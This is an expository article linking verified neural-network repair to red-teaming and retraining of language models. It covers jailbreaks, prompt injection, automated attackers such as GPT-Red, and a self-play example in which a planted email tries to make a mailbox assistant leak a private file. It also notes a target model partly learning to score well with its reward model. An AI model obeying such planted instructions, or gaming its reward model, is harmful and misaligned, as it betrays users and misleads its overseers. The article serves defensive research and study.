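# Red-teaming and retraining language models as counterexample-guided repair

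## The repair loop with a verifier and its counterpart for language models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. To write a reply, a program repeatedly picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell by inspecting them how it will answer a given prompt.

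Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning can turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses requests for help with, for example, a burglary. Because fine-tuning changes the same weights the model uses for everything else, training on one kind of prompt can change the replies to others.

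A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The user usually writes it, typically using persuasion and disguise. Prompt injection is a different attack, and it works best on models that read outside material. Someone plants an instruction in a web page, an email or a document, and the model reads it while doing a job for its user and follows it as though the user had given it. The user is therefore often the victim. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and they call it direct injection when the attacker types the instruction into the prompt. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that covers both forms, according to the OECD's summary of it.

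Red teaming is a deliberate search for such failures, which developers run or commission to find them before malicious users do. The attackers may be employees, outside specialists or other language models. They produce a list of prompts and the bad replies to them. An empty list doesn't rule out failures, since other people or a longer search might find some.

Developers commonly fine-tune a language model on the failures that red teaming finds, so that it answers those prompts properly, and then red-team it again. Engineers who verify small neural networks, such as those that might steer a drone, use a very similar loop called counterexample-guided repair. One program looks for an input on which the network violates a stated rule, another changes the weights until the network satisfies the rule on that input, and the two take turns. Unlike red teaming, this loop can end with a proof that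 no input in the stated range violates the rule. How much of the theory carries over to language models depends on which parts of the loop have a real equivalent there, so the loop for small networks has to be examined part by part first.

### The loop in its exact form

Repair starts from a specification, a statement of which outputs the network may give for every input in a given set. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 small networks, each of which takes five numbers describing the position and speed of two aircraft and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Engineers have written ten safety properties for it, and *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) uses one as its running example: if the other aircraft is far away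 and much slower, "clear of conflict" must never get the highest score, which would make it the least favoured advisory. The property covers infinitely many inputs, because it applies to every combination of distances, angles and speeds in a certain range. An input on which the network breaks the property is a counterexample.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write the task as an optimisation problem:

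> minimise J(θ) subject to f_Sat(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for all x in X

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, X for the set of inputs that the specification covers, and net_θ(x) for the network's output on x. The satisfaction function f_Sat is zero or positive when the specification allows the output and negative when it does not, with lower values for worse violations. For the aircraft property, it is the highest score among the other four advisories minus the score of "clear of conflict". J measures how much the repair harms ordinary performance, for instance by the training loss or the distance between the new weights and the old ones. Without J, a network that gives the same harmless output to every input would often solve the problem.

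The difficulty is the phrase "for all x in X". It stands for infinitely many constraints, one per input, and no solver can take them in one by one. The repair algorithm therefore works with a finite list of inputs and lets the list grow:

1. Find weights that minimise J while satisfying the constraint at every counterexample on the list. In the opening round the list is empty.
2. Have a verifier search all of X for the input where f_Sat is lowest.
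3. If that lowest value is zero or more, stop. Otherwise add the input to the list and go back to step 1.

A verifier, in this sense, finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it finds none, there are none. A falsifier also searches for counterexamples but lacks that guarantee. It may be very good at finding them, and much faster than a verifier, but its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

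In their 2023 paper, Boetius and his co-authors apply the words "sound" and "complete" to the search for counterexamples. Roughly, a search is sound if the counterexamples it reports are real, and complete if it finds one whenever there is one. In what follows, "sound" has its more common meaning, where a checker is sound if it reports that a property holds only when the property does hold. A search that is complete in their sense gives a sound checker, because the property must hold if the search finds no counterexample.

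The loop comes from program synthesis. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues used it in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006) to fill the holes in unfinished programs. One solver chose contents for the holes that worked on the inputs collected so far, and another looked for an input on which the completed program still failed.

The list of counterexamples only grows, so the repair in round 20 must also satisfy the constraints from rounds 1 to 19, and a failure that the loop has removed at some input cannot return at that input. The loop stops only after a verifier has searched the whole of X without finding a violation, so if it stops, the specification holds. Boetius and colleagues also prove that when the loop stops, the network minimises J among those that meet the specification. The reasoning is short if each round finds the best possible weights. Each round's problem has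 fewer constraints than the full problem, so its best J is at least as good as the full problem's best J. If the solution then satisfies all the constraints, no other network that meets the specification can have a better J.

Working tools follow the formula only loosely. SpecRepair adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss for each counterexample that the network still gets wrong, and adjusts the weight of each penalty during training. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, change the training data instead. In their toy example, an input of zero or less must give an output of zero or less, but the network returns 10 for the input −3. They compute the nearest permitted output, 0, add the pair (−3, 0) and some points sampled around it to the training set, and train again. Fine-tuning a language model on corrected replies does much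 the same with text. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes a version that trains until the loss is exactly zero before each call to the verifier. It also samples several points near every counterexample, in the hope that the network learns sensible behaviour for the whole neighbourhood rather than memorising one point.

A penalty or an extra training example encourages the network to handle a counterexample correctly but, unlike a constraint, doesn't guarantee it. An old counterexample can therefore return, but the verifier that these tools run at the end would catch it.

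SpecRepair does nearly all its searching with a fast falsifier and runs a verifier only when the falsifier finds no counterexample. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that the verifier typically has to run only once. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the tool resumes repair, and it gives up after a fixed number of steps. So for most of its running time, a good repair tool does what a red team and a fine-tuning team do, using an incomplete search and soft corrections. The difference is that the tool runs a verifier at the end.

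### When the loop is sure to stop

Everything good about the algorithm depends on its stopping, and it is surprisingly hard to determine whether it does. Boetius and colleagues settle the question for some cases but leave the most interesting one open.

Suppose that f_Sat(net_θ(x)) is linear in x, as it is for a linear regression model under a linear rule, and that X is a closed polytope such as a box. A linear function on a box takes its lowest value at a corner, so the worst counterexample is always a corner, and a box has finitely many. A box with five inputs has 32. Sooner or later the verifier must return a corner that is already on the list. But the current weights satisfy the constraint at every input on the list. The lowest value in the whole box is therefore zero or more, and the loop stops. A similar argument covers single neurons, whose output only rises or only falls as one moves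 along any one input, so that the search for the worst point again leads to a corner. (The verifier has to prefer corners when several inputs tie for worst, which is easy to arrange.)

Both features of the algorithm appear in that proof. Without the growing list, a corner that came up twice would mean nothing.

If the input set is unbounded, the loop can run forever. The paper's simplest construction has one weight, and the worst counterexample is always an input at least as large as that weight. Each repair raises the weight to at least one more than the counterexample, so the verifier's next counterexample is larger, and both grow without bound. A weight of −1 would satisfy the specification, but every repair moves the weight further from that value.

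It is unknown whether the repair loop always terminates for real networks with bounded inputs, the case that covers the aircraft properties and most work on image classifiers. The worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change, so termination can't be proved by counting the region's corners. The counterexamples also can't diverge to infinity, which rules out the easy way to construct a loop that never ends.

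Even for linear regression, the loop can also fail to terminate if the verifier may return any counterexample rather than the worst one. This result matters most for red teaming, since no red team can claim to have found the worst prompt. The same paper also reports experiments on several kinds of small network, including 34 instances from ACAS Xu and 50 from a handwritten-digit classifier. They compared a verifier that always returned the worst input with one that stopped at the first counterexample it found, and both achieved repair. On the ACAS Xu and digit networks, stopping at the first counterexample usually made repair faster because each search took much less time, although repair with worst-case counterexamples more often took fewer rounds. The paper does not explain why the loop terminates in practice without a guarantee, leaving that question for later work.

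This is doubtful reassurance for language-model developers. The aircraft networks have six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, or about 13,000 weights, and each digit specification covered small neighbourhoods of 25 images. The experiments also had a verifier at the end of the loop to confirm that a run that seemed finished had no counterexamples left.

Zavatteri and colleagues have the same gap in their version of the loop. They grant that it may run for a very long time or forever, since the possible inputs are uncountable, but argue from learning theory that it should end with high probability. They leave the fuller theory for later publications. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, argue more bluntly that repair by fine-tuning gives up any guarantee of termination or progress. They instead use controllers that divide the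 space of situations into finitely many cells and assign one action to each, so that a repair can change the action in a few cells and leave the rest exactly as they were. The constraints accumulate from round to round, as in the 2023 algorithm, and because there are finitely many cells, they can prove that the procedure ends, though it may end by reporting "unknown" instead of a safe controller. A language model has no such cells to repair separately, because all prompts share its weights, and a change made for one prompt affects others in ways that nobody can trace in advance.

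### A network with one weight

The example behind the result about arbitrary counterexamples uses a network with a single weight θ that computes net(x) = θ − x. The inputs run from 0 to 1, and the output must never be negative. The cost J is the absolute value of θ, so each repair picks the θ closest to zero that works. θ must be at least 1 for the output to be non-negative at every input, so the best repair is θ = 1.

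When the list of counterexamples is empty, the optimal weight is θ = 0, and every input above 0 fails. A verifier that finds the worst input returns x = 1, where the output is −1. The repair now has to satisfy θ − 1 ≥ 0, which gives θ = 1. The verifier searches again and finds that the lowest output is 0, so the loop ends after one repair.

Now suppose a verifier returns 1/6, which is also a counterexample because 0 − 1/6 is negative. The smallest repair is θ = 1/6. The verifier next returns 1/4, then 3/10, and θ rises to match each one. In general, it returns 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N. Each input is slightly above the current θ and therefore fails, but none reaches 1/2.

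| Round | Counterexample returned, and new θ | Size of the violation found | Share of inputs that still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 0.17 | 83% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.083 | 75% |
| 3 | 3/10 | 0.05 | 70% |
| 10 | 5/12 | 0.0076 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.490 | 0.0001 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.499 | 0.000001 | 50.1% |

Inputs above θ fail, so as θ approaches 1/2, their share falls towards one half but always stays just above it. The loop never stops, and even the limit θ = 1/2 does not satisfy the specification.

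The log of this run would look healthy even though the violation at the input x = 1 stayed above one half throughout. Every round found a real failure and removed it, and no earlier fix came undone. The failures also became milder, from a violation of 0.17 in the first round to about a millionth in round 1,000. Someone who saw only those figures might well conclude that only trivial failures remained.

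The sequence is contrived. A verifier that drew its counterexample at random from all the inputs that still fail would, on average, halve the failing share each round, and after ten rounds the average share would be below 0.1%. This loop would also almost surely never stop, since θ would approach 1 without reaching it, but few people would mind. So the log does not show how bad the situation is, because that depends on how the search picks among the failures, and in particular on whether it never visits some region of X. A red team whose members share a language, habits and a library of known tricks does not draw at random.

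Repairing more than the single point also helps. If each repair corrected the network on every input within 0.05 of the counterexample, θ would rise by at least 0.05 per round, and even the rigged verifier would run out of counterexamples within 20 rounds. This is a reason to sample around each counterexample, as the tools above do. However, a handful of samples does not guarantee correct behaviour throughout the neighbourhood, and in a larger network it is much less clear which inputs count as near.

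### Prompts as a finite set

The open question about bounded inputs concerns numbers that can vary continuously, but the set of possible prompts is finite because a model accepts a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. For finite sets, Solar-Lezama and colleagues give a termination argument that is older and simpler than anything in the 2023 paper. If an input has m bits, there are 2^m possible inputs, and in the worst case each turns up once as a counterexample, after which there is nothing left to check. This holds whether the verifier returns the worst counterexample or just any, and the rigged sequence above could not go on forever over a finite set.

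The loop therefore ends in principle for language models, but the bound is too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph.

In program synthesis, the loop stops long before its worst-case bound. For example, the 2006 system completed one round of the AES cipher, which takes a 128-bit block and a key and so has more than 10^38 possible inputs. The solver had to fill in tables of 32,768 bits, and it finished after 655 rounds of the loop. Across the benchmarks, the number of loop rounds grew with the number of unknown bits and hardly at all with the number of possible inputs. This suggests that a modest set of well-chosen failures can determine the right behaviour everywhere, but a language model has billions of unknowns, and no one knows whether the pattern holds there. Language models also lack an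 exact verifier like the one used for the cipher, which took up about five-sixths of the solving time.

The finite argument also rests on two assumptions that fine-tuning does not meet. The first is that each repair satisfies every constraint on the list. If fixing prompt A can break prompt B, and fixing B can break A again, the loop can run forever on just those two prompts. The second is that a prompt either always fails or never fails. Language models usually choose their tokens at random, so the same prompt can get a good reply on one try and a bad one on the next. A prompt that fails once in a thousand tries has about a 90% chance of passing a hundred tries in a row. A proper specification would have to limit the probability of a forbidden reply, and checking that limit takes more than one try even for a single prompt.

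### The parts side by side

For a language model, the specification is usually a plain-language policy about what the model should refuse and how it should otherwise behave. A rule such as "do not help people plan violence" does not yield an f_Sat, so a judge decides whether each reply is a failure. The judge can be a person, a program or another language model, and it can make mistakes. The theory does not account for such mistakes because it defines f_Sat as correct, which means that the model meets the specification when the loop stops. If the loop relies on a judge, the model may still violate the policy after the judge is satisfied.

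The input set of a language model is harder to define than the count of 10^500 suggests. A conversation has many turns, and a model that reads web pages takes in whatever those pages contain. The search in ACAS Xu began with a written range for each input, whereas a red team mostly discovers its input set as it works.

For language models, the red team takes the place of the verifier, but it is only a falsifier, however skilled its members are. Nobody has a sound checker for whether a model follows a rule such as the one about violence on all prompts. This is the largest gap in the comparison, because the guarantee at the end of repair comes from the verifier alone. Without the verifier, SpecRepair would still be a decent way to improve a network, but it would guarantee nothing about the inputs that the search missed.

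Fine-tuning on the failures replaces the removal step. Developers can keep old failures in the training data, and can mix in ordinary examples so that the model stays useful, which does roughly the job of J. Neither measure turns a past failure into a constraint. And since no proof ever arrives to end the loop, something else has to. The budget runs out, or the release date comes, or the attack success rate falls below some target. (That rate is the share of attempts, or else the share of test cases, in which the judge records a failure, and the two can differ a great deal when attackers get many attempts at each case.)

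| Part of the loop | Small network with a verifier | Language model with a red team |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A function f_Sat that is zero or positive exactly when the rule allows the output | A written policy, and a fallible judge who applies it reply by reply |
| Input set | A region of numbers with stated limits | All prompts and conversations up to the maximum length, including text from outside sources; finite, but far too large to search |
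| Verifier | A search of the whole set, which returns a counterexample or proves that there is none | People or programs who look for failures and cannot show that none exist |
| Removal step | New weights that minimise J and satisfy the constraint at every past counterexample | Fine-tuning on the failures found, often mixed with ordinary examples; earlier fixes may come undone |
| Stopping rule | The verifier finds no violation, and the specification therefore holds | Time or money runs out, or the attack success rate falls below a target |

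## How red-team-and-retrain cycles are run

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) gives an unusually full account of one such cycle, used on the Phi-3 family of language models. In this "break-fix" loop, one team fine-tunes the model, an independent red team attacks it, and the findings shape the next round of fine-tuning. Cycles elsewhere have much the same steps, although programs often do the work that Microsoft's staff did.

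### A single round

Someone first has to decide which harms to look for. Microsoft's red team took its categories from a company standard, including hate speech, violence, sexual content and phishing. These categories did not have to match those in the fine-tuning data, so the red team had some chance of finding harms the trainers had not prepared for. Researchers often start from public lists of harmful requests instead. *MTSA* (2025), which presents a multi-round method for longer conversations, pooled 3,740 requests from five such lists and kept 2,073.

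Microsoft's red team then searched for failures by playing two kinds of user, one who asks directly for harmful content and one who knows some public jailbreaks. Both tried single prompts and conversations of several turns. PyRIT, an open-source tool, automated much of this work. Neither kind of user was an expert who invents new attacks, which limits what the search could find.

In the Phi-3 cycle, PyRIT also scored the replies, and members of the red team then corrected its mistakes by hand. Fully automated cycles use a reward model to score replies. A reward model is a network trained on people's ratings to predict how they would rate a new reply.

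To learn from a failure, the model also needs to see a better reply. A person or a stronger model can write one. (Microsoft had GPT-4 rewrite the replies in some public datasets.) The model under repair can also supply its own. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) sampled answers from that model and kept only those that two reward models rated as both safe and helpful. Helpfulness matters because a model that learned from flat refusals alone might well start refusing everything. In one example, a prompt asks what people who want to skip taxes would ask their accountant. The model replied that skipping taxes is illegal and then listed questions about lawful deductions. This answer qualified, with scores of 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness. Another prompt asked for a tweet accusing someone of taking hard drugs. The model's flat refusal got the same safety score but did not qualify,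 because it scored only 0.27 for helpfulness.

Ordinary examples also help against that. Microsoft mixed its safety data with general training data. According to Ge and colleagues, Meta needed about ten times as much helpfulness data as safety data for Llama 2-Chat.

After fine-tuning, the developers test the model again. Microsoft trained several candidates on different mixtures of data, compared them on benchmarks, and passed the promising ones to the red team. One benchmark, XSTest, has 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer. The final version of Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts, but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused fewer of both, at 79% and 12.4%. Red teaming can't determine which model is better, because that depends on how much wrongly refusing a user matters. The developers use the test results to decide whether to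 run another round.

### Three ways to train on a failure

Suppose a model has given a bad reply, y⁻, to a prompt x that asks for help with a burglary, and the developers also have a better reply, y⁺.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developers train the model on x followed by y⁺, adjusting the weights to make each token of y⁺ more likely. Training does not use the bad reply, so that reply becomes less likely only as a side effect.

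Preference training uses both replies. Microsoft used a method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises the following loss for each pair:

> −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, and π₀ is the same probability in a frozen copy from before this stage. β is a positive constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the good reply becomes more likely relative to the bad one, compared with the frozen copy. This can happen even when both replies become less likely, as long as the bad one's probability falls by a larger factor. The formula does not force the probability of the bad reply below any set limit, as a constraint in a repair problem would.

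With reinforcement learning, the developers don't need either reply. The model writes its own answers to x, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can therefore learn replies that nobody thought to write down, but the outcome depends heavily on the reward model. In self-play, the attacker and the defender both learn this way, against each other.

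Anthropic's early red-teaming work offers some support for reinforcement learning. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) compared four types of model at sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters and released 38,961 attacks. Among models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the larger ones were harder to attack successfully, while the other types showed no trend with size. But the study compared finished models, so it didn't measure the effect of repeated rounds of training.

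Microsoft's team combined supervised fine-tuning with preference training, and turned the red team's findings into data for whichever worked better.

### From crowdworkers to competing models

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran an early version of the cycle at Facebook, with crowdworkers as the attackers. The model under repair was a classifier that labels messages as offensive or safe, not a chatbot. Workers earned a point for each message they wrote that they considered offensive but the classifier labeled safe. They could earn up to five points, with two tries for each. After every 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them, along with the messages from earlier rounds and nine safe messages for every offensive one.

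Over three rounds, the workers' average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then to 1.6. In a fourth round, the workers wrote replies within an existing conversation, and their average rose to 2.89. A conversation lets people be offensive with words that are harmless on their own. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" becomes offensive when it answers "Should I hurt myself?"

To find out whether the attacking itself mattered, Dinan and colleagues trained another classifier on 3,000 offensive messages that workers had written without trying to fool a model. They tested both classifiers on messages from the three attack rounds, using F1, a score out of 100 that combines how many offensive messages a classifier catches with how often the messages it flags are offensive. The classifier trained on the attack rounds scored 67.6 and the other 41.8. The attackers' messages contained almost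 no swearing and more negation and figures of speech, such as "snakes hiding in the grass", so the classifier learned something from them that it had not learned from ordinary insults. Part of the gap may just be familiarity, since the test messages came from the same rounds as the training messages. On ordinary insults, the classifier trained on the attack rounds scored lower than the other, 83.7 against 88.0. The cycle also reduced F1 from 83.3 to 78.0 on the Wikipedia comments that the original classifier had learned from.

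A crowd can write about a few thousand messages at reasonable cost. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues replaced the crowd with a language model. They used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher to write half a million questions for a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller classifier flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, for a total of 18,444 failures.

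Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning to provoke offensive replies, and its success rate per question rose above 40%. But 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", and most of these resembled "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Fine-tuning the chatbot on those questions would mainly teach it to avoid offensive replies to questions about invisibility. They could keep the questions more varied by penalizing the attacker for how far its word probabilities drifted from their starting values, but this lowered the success rate.

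The study ran no repair rounds, so it has no before-and-after figure. In a post about the work, DeepMind (2022) proposed four fixes: blocking risky phrases, deleting offensive text from the training data, adding an example of good behaviour to the chatbot's standing prompt, and training the model to make the harmful reply less likely. An obvious candidate for deletion was a joke about dyslexia that appeared 546 times in the training text.

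Ge and colleagues, at Meta, retrained both the attacker model and the target model over repeated rounds. Both started from the same 65-billion-parameter model, and about 1,700 hand-written prompts served as the attacker's initial examples. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, and the target answered them. Prompts that drew unsafe answers went into the attacker's next training set. When an answer was both safe and helpful, the prompt and answer went into the target's next training set.

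Under this sorting, when the target gives one answer per prompt, the prompts that break it train only the attacker, and the target learns from similar prompts that it already handled well. Counterexample-guided repair, by contrast, imposes its constraints at exactly the inputs that failed. Ge and colleagues partly made up for this difference by generating extra answers under a safety instruction in the first round and sampling several answers to each prompt in the last, so a prompt that had drawn one bad answer could still contribute a good one to the target's training.

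The violation rates below are the shares of test prompts for which the safety reward model gave the target's answer less than 0.5.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts kept out of training | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's public set of harmful prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

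The attacker did slightly better in round 2 even though the target improved on both fixed sets. This suggests the attacker's training was keeping up with the target at that stage, but it fell behind afterwards.

The paper's headline result is an 85% fall in the violation rate, from 31.4% to 4.8%, but the reward model that measured it had also chosen the training answers. Human raters found a 54% fall on the same prompts, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The reward model flagged more violations than the raters before the cycle and fewer afterwards, as one would expect if the target had partly learned to score well with the reward model rather than to avoid violations. Helpfulness scores on the researchers' own test questions fell by 3 to 4% between rounds 1 and 4.

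Microsoft's cycle again included human attackers, who used PyRIT to work at scale. After several rounds, the Phi-3 models produced on average 75% less harmful content on a set of prompts that the red team had used. Since the red team's findings had guided the fine-tuning, this mostly measures how well the cycle repaired the failures it had found. In new tests on Phi-3.5-MoE, a multilingual successor, the red team could still elicit sexual and violent content through role-play over several turns in all four languages it tried.

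### Many examples from one failure

Some repair tools for small networks sample extra points near each counterexample, but text has no obvious measure of nearness. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) instead used a language model to generate the nearby examples. Given one successful jailbreak, the model wrote variants that kept the strategy but changed the harmful request, up to 1,000 for each strategy.

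The researchers used the variants to fine-tune an input guard, a separate model that checks each prompt before the chatbot sees it. In tests with six strategies and three chatbots, the guard learned from one observed example of each strategy plus its variants. About 12% of the test attacks still succeeded without variants, compared with 1.3% with the full 1,000. For the test without variants, the researchers repeated the single example until the dataset was the same size, so the improvement came from more varied examples rather than more data.

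The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the kinds the guard had been trained on, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions, such as a request in a cipher that the training examples had not used. These are large gains from so little evidence, and refusals of harmless prompts barely rose. However, all the altered versions were related to strategies in the training examples, and the method cannot generate more examples of a new strategy until somebody notices the first one.

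Peng and colleagues propose watching for new jailbreaks and patching them quickly, rather than trying to build a defence that withstands every attack from the start. They say this approach suits harms that require a long series of answers, because there is time to intervene, but is much less suitable when a single reply could do great damage. They also warn that attackers who know how the patching works may be able to design attacks that avoid it.

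### Retraining a filter instead of the model

Repairing the input guard instead of fine-tuning the chatbot leaves the chatbot's weights alone, so the repair cannot spoil answers to unrelated prompts, although the guard may block some prompts that it should let through. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) check both the input and the output. One classifier reads the user's input, and another follows the reply token by token, estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate gets too high.

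The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts advice on acquiring certain chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes examples of both kinds, and other programs paraphrase and translate them and add known jailbreaks. An automated red team adds new attacks. The developers then fine-tune the classifiers on all of this and ordinary harmless text. When the policy changes, they can edit the list and generate new data.

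Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype guarded by a classifier. Only one reported jailbreak got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and it exploited a software error that let text through after the classifier had flagged it. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product.

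For the next version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted content and set limits on how many harmless prompts the system could wrongly refuse, rather than minimising the harm to ordinary performance. On everyday multi-turn conversations, for instance, the limit was half a percentage point more than before. They then chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. The new system refused over 95% of a set of attacks that included strategies absent from its training data, compared with 14% without classifiers. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. However, the 95% figure comes from automated tests, whereas the prototype had faced determined human attackers.

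Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested successive versions of the classifiers, before and after deployment, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (Anthropic, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). They had much better access than the bounty participants, including models without safeguards, records of known weaknesses and live classifier scores.

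Anthropic's response depended on the finding. It patched a weakness that let false claims that a human had already reviewed the content get past the classifiers. It rebuilt the safeguard architecture in response to a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack. Fine-tuning on examples is therefore only one possible repair, and sometimes the wrong one. Testing continued with the next generation of the system. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) credit both institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI with red-teaming various versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

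### What brings a cycle to an end

The crowdworkers at Facebook were still scoring 1.6 points out of five in their third round, so the classifier was certainly still beatable. Dinan and colleagues had by then gathered 1,000 messages per round, and they moved on from single messages to conversations, apparently because their data collection plan called for it.

Ge and colleagues came closer to using a target rate to decide when to stop. They stopped after round 4 because they judged the target model reasonably safe and because the attacker, which by then succeeded only about 10% of the time, no longer gave them enough material for another round. They expected further progress to require other kinds of attack or human red-teamers.

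Microsoft repeated the cycle while preparing the Phi-3 models and used the evaluations to choose which version to publish. The release was the natural end of the cycle, because a developer cannot retrain copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can continue the cycle after release, as Anthropic did. By September 2025, government testers had built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was using the result to improve its safeguards again.

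## The case that repeated rounds make models harder to break

No red team can show that it has found every failure, so people who defend these cycles have to argue that it doesn't need to. Their best argument is that a failure does harm only if somebody finds it, and finding it takes time, skill and attempts. If each round removes the failures that are easiest to find, the next attacker has to work harder than the last. Modern encryption relies on a similar limit on attackers. In principle anyone can break a cipher by trying every key, but nobody has enough computers to do it.

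The argument fails if the search stays the same from round to round. The model learns to resist that search, the search stops finding failures, and the developers learn little about attackers who search differently. Meta's cycle ended partly because its attacker had become too weak to supply new material. A long-running cycle therefore needs an attacker that improves along with the model.

Two groups have built attackers of this kind. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe one that OpenAI uses on its own products. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, present a smaller academic system called Self-RedTeam. Wallace and colleagues expect what they call a flywheel, in which each new model is harder to break and so gives the next attacker better practice, and that improved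 attacker then helps make the following model even harder to break.

On this view, the search for failures can be incomplete as long as it stays ahead of the people who would misuse the model. That is a weaker goal than proof. If the view is right, attacks should succeed less often on each new model even as the attacker improves, and the gains should extend to attacks that were not in the training data.

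### Self-play, step by step

Both systems use self-play. GPT-Red is the attacker in OpenAI's version, and it specialises in prompt injection. Suppose the defender is an assistant with access to a mailbox, and its user wants a summary of a supplier's recent messages. One pass through the training then goes as follows:

1. A program samples a task, here the mailbox job, and picks a defender model to do it.
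2. The program chooses what the attacker may edit, such as the body of one email, and gives it a goal, such as making the defender send a private file to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts its email, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the email is valid. An attacker that breaks the rules, for instance by using a format that the mail system would never produce, gets a reward of zero.
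5. The program puts the email into the mailbox, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. The program computes two rewards. The attacker earns one if it reached its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The restrictions in step 2 reflect what a real attacker could do. A stranger can send an email but can't rewrite the user's instructions, so GPT-Red may change only one tool response (the text that a search engine or other tool returns to the model) or a few unprivileged files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will alter. After a trial, it sometimes also sees everything the defender did and the probabilities of the defender's tokens, which is more information than most outsiders would have.

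The trials in step 3 make a large difference even without special training. Wallace and colleagues gave an ordinary model a fixed number of queries to a defender. The model succeeded more often when it used the queries to refine an attack than when it used them for unrelated attempts, and the gap widened with more queries.

In step 6, the defender earns its reward only if it finishes the task, because it could otherwise win by ignoring every email. It must read the message, use the facts in it and disregard the planted instruction. This also lets OpenAI reuse the tasks that already teach its models to browse, code or manage a calendar, by letting the attacker control one part of each. Tasks added later to teach new skills can be used the same way, which gives the attacker new places to attack.

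In counterexample-guided repair terms, the attacker is a falsifier and the reinforcement learning is the removal step. But self-play has no growing list of constraints. None of the seven steps makes the defender face earlier attacks again unless the attacker happens to repeat them.

### Keeping the attacker from repeating itself

DeepMind's 2022 attacker ended up asking about invisibility in most of its questions. When OpenAI ran self-play with a single defender, the attacker also often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many defenders helped, especially when those defenders were robust to different kinds of attack. No single trick then beats them all, so the attacker does better by probing each opponent for its particular weakness. In one run, they trained an attacker against nine frozen models and replayed the attacks that had beaten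 each model on the other eight. Some did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to its opponents.

Players in self-play can also cycle through the same strategies without improving. An attacker might learn a second trick to get past the defence against its first, forget the first, and return to it once the defender has forgotten how to stop it. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of an attacker and a defender throughout a smaller experiment and matched them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every copy of the defender. When they trained an attacker without updating the defender, it did well mainly against that defender and worse against others.

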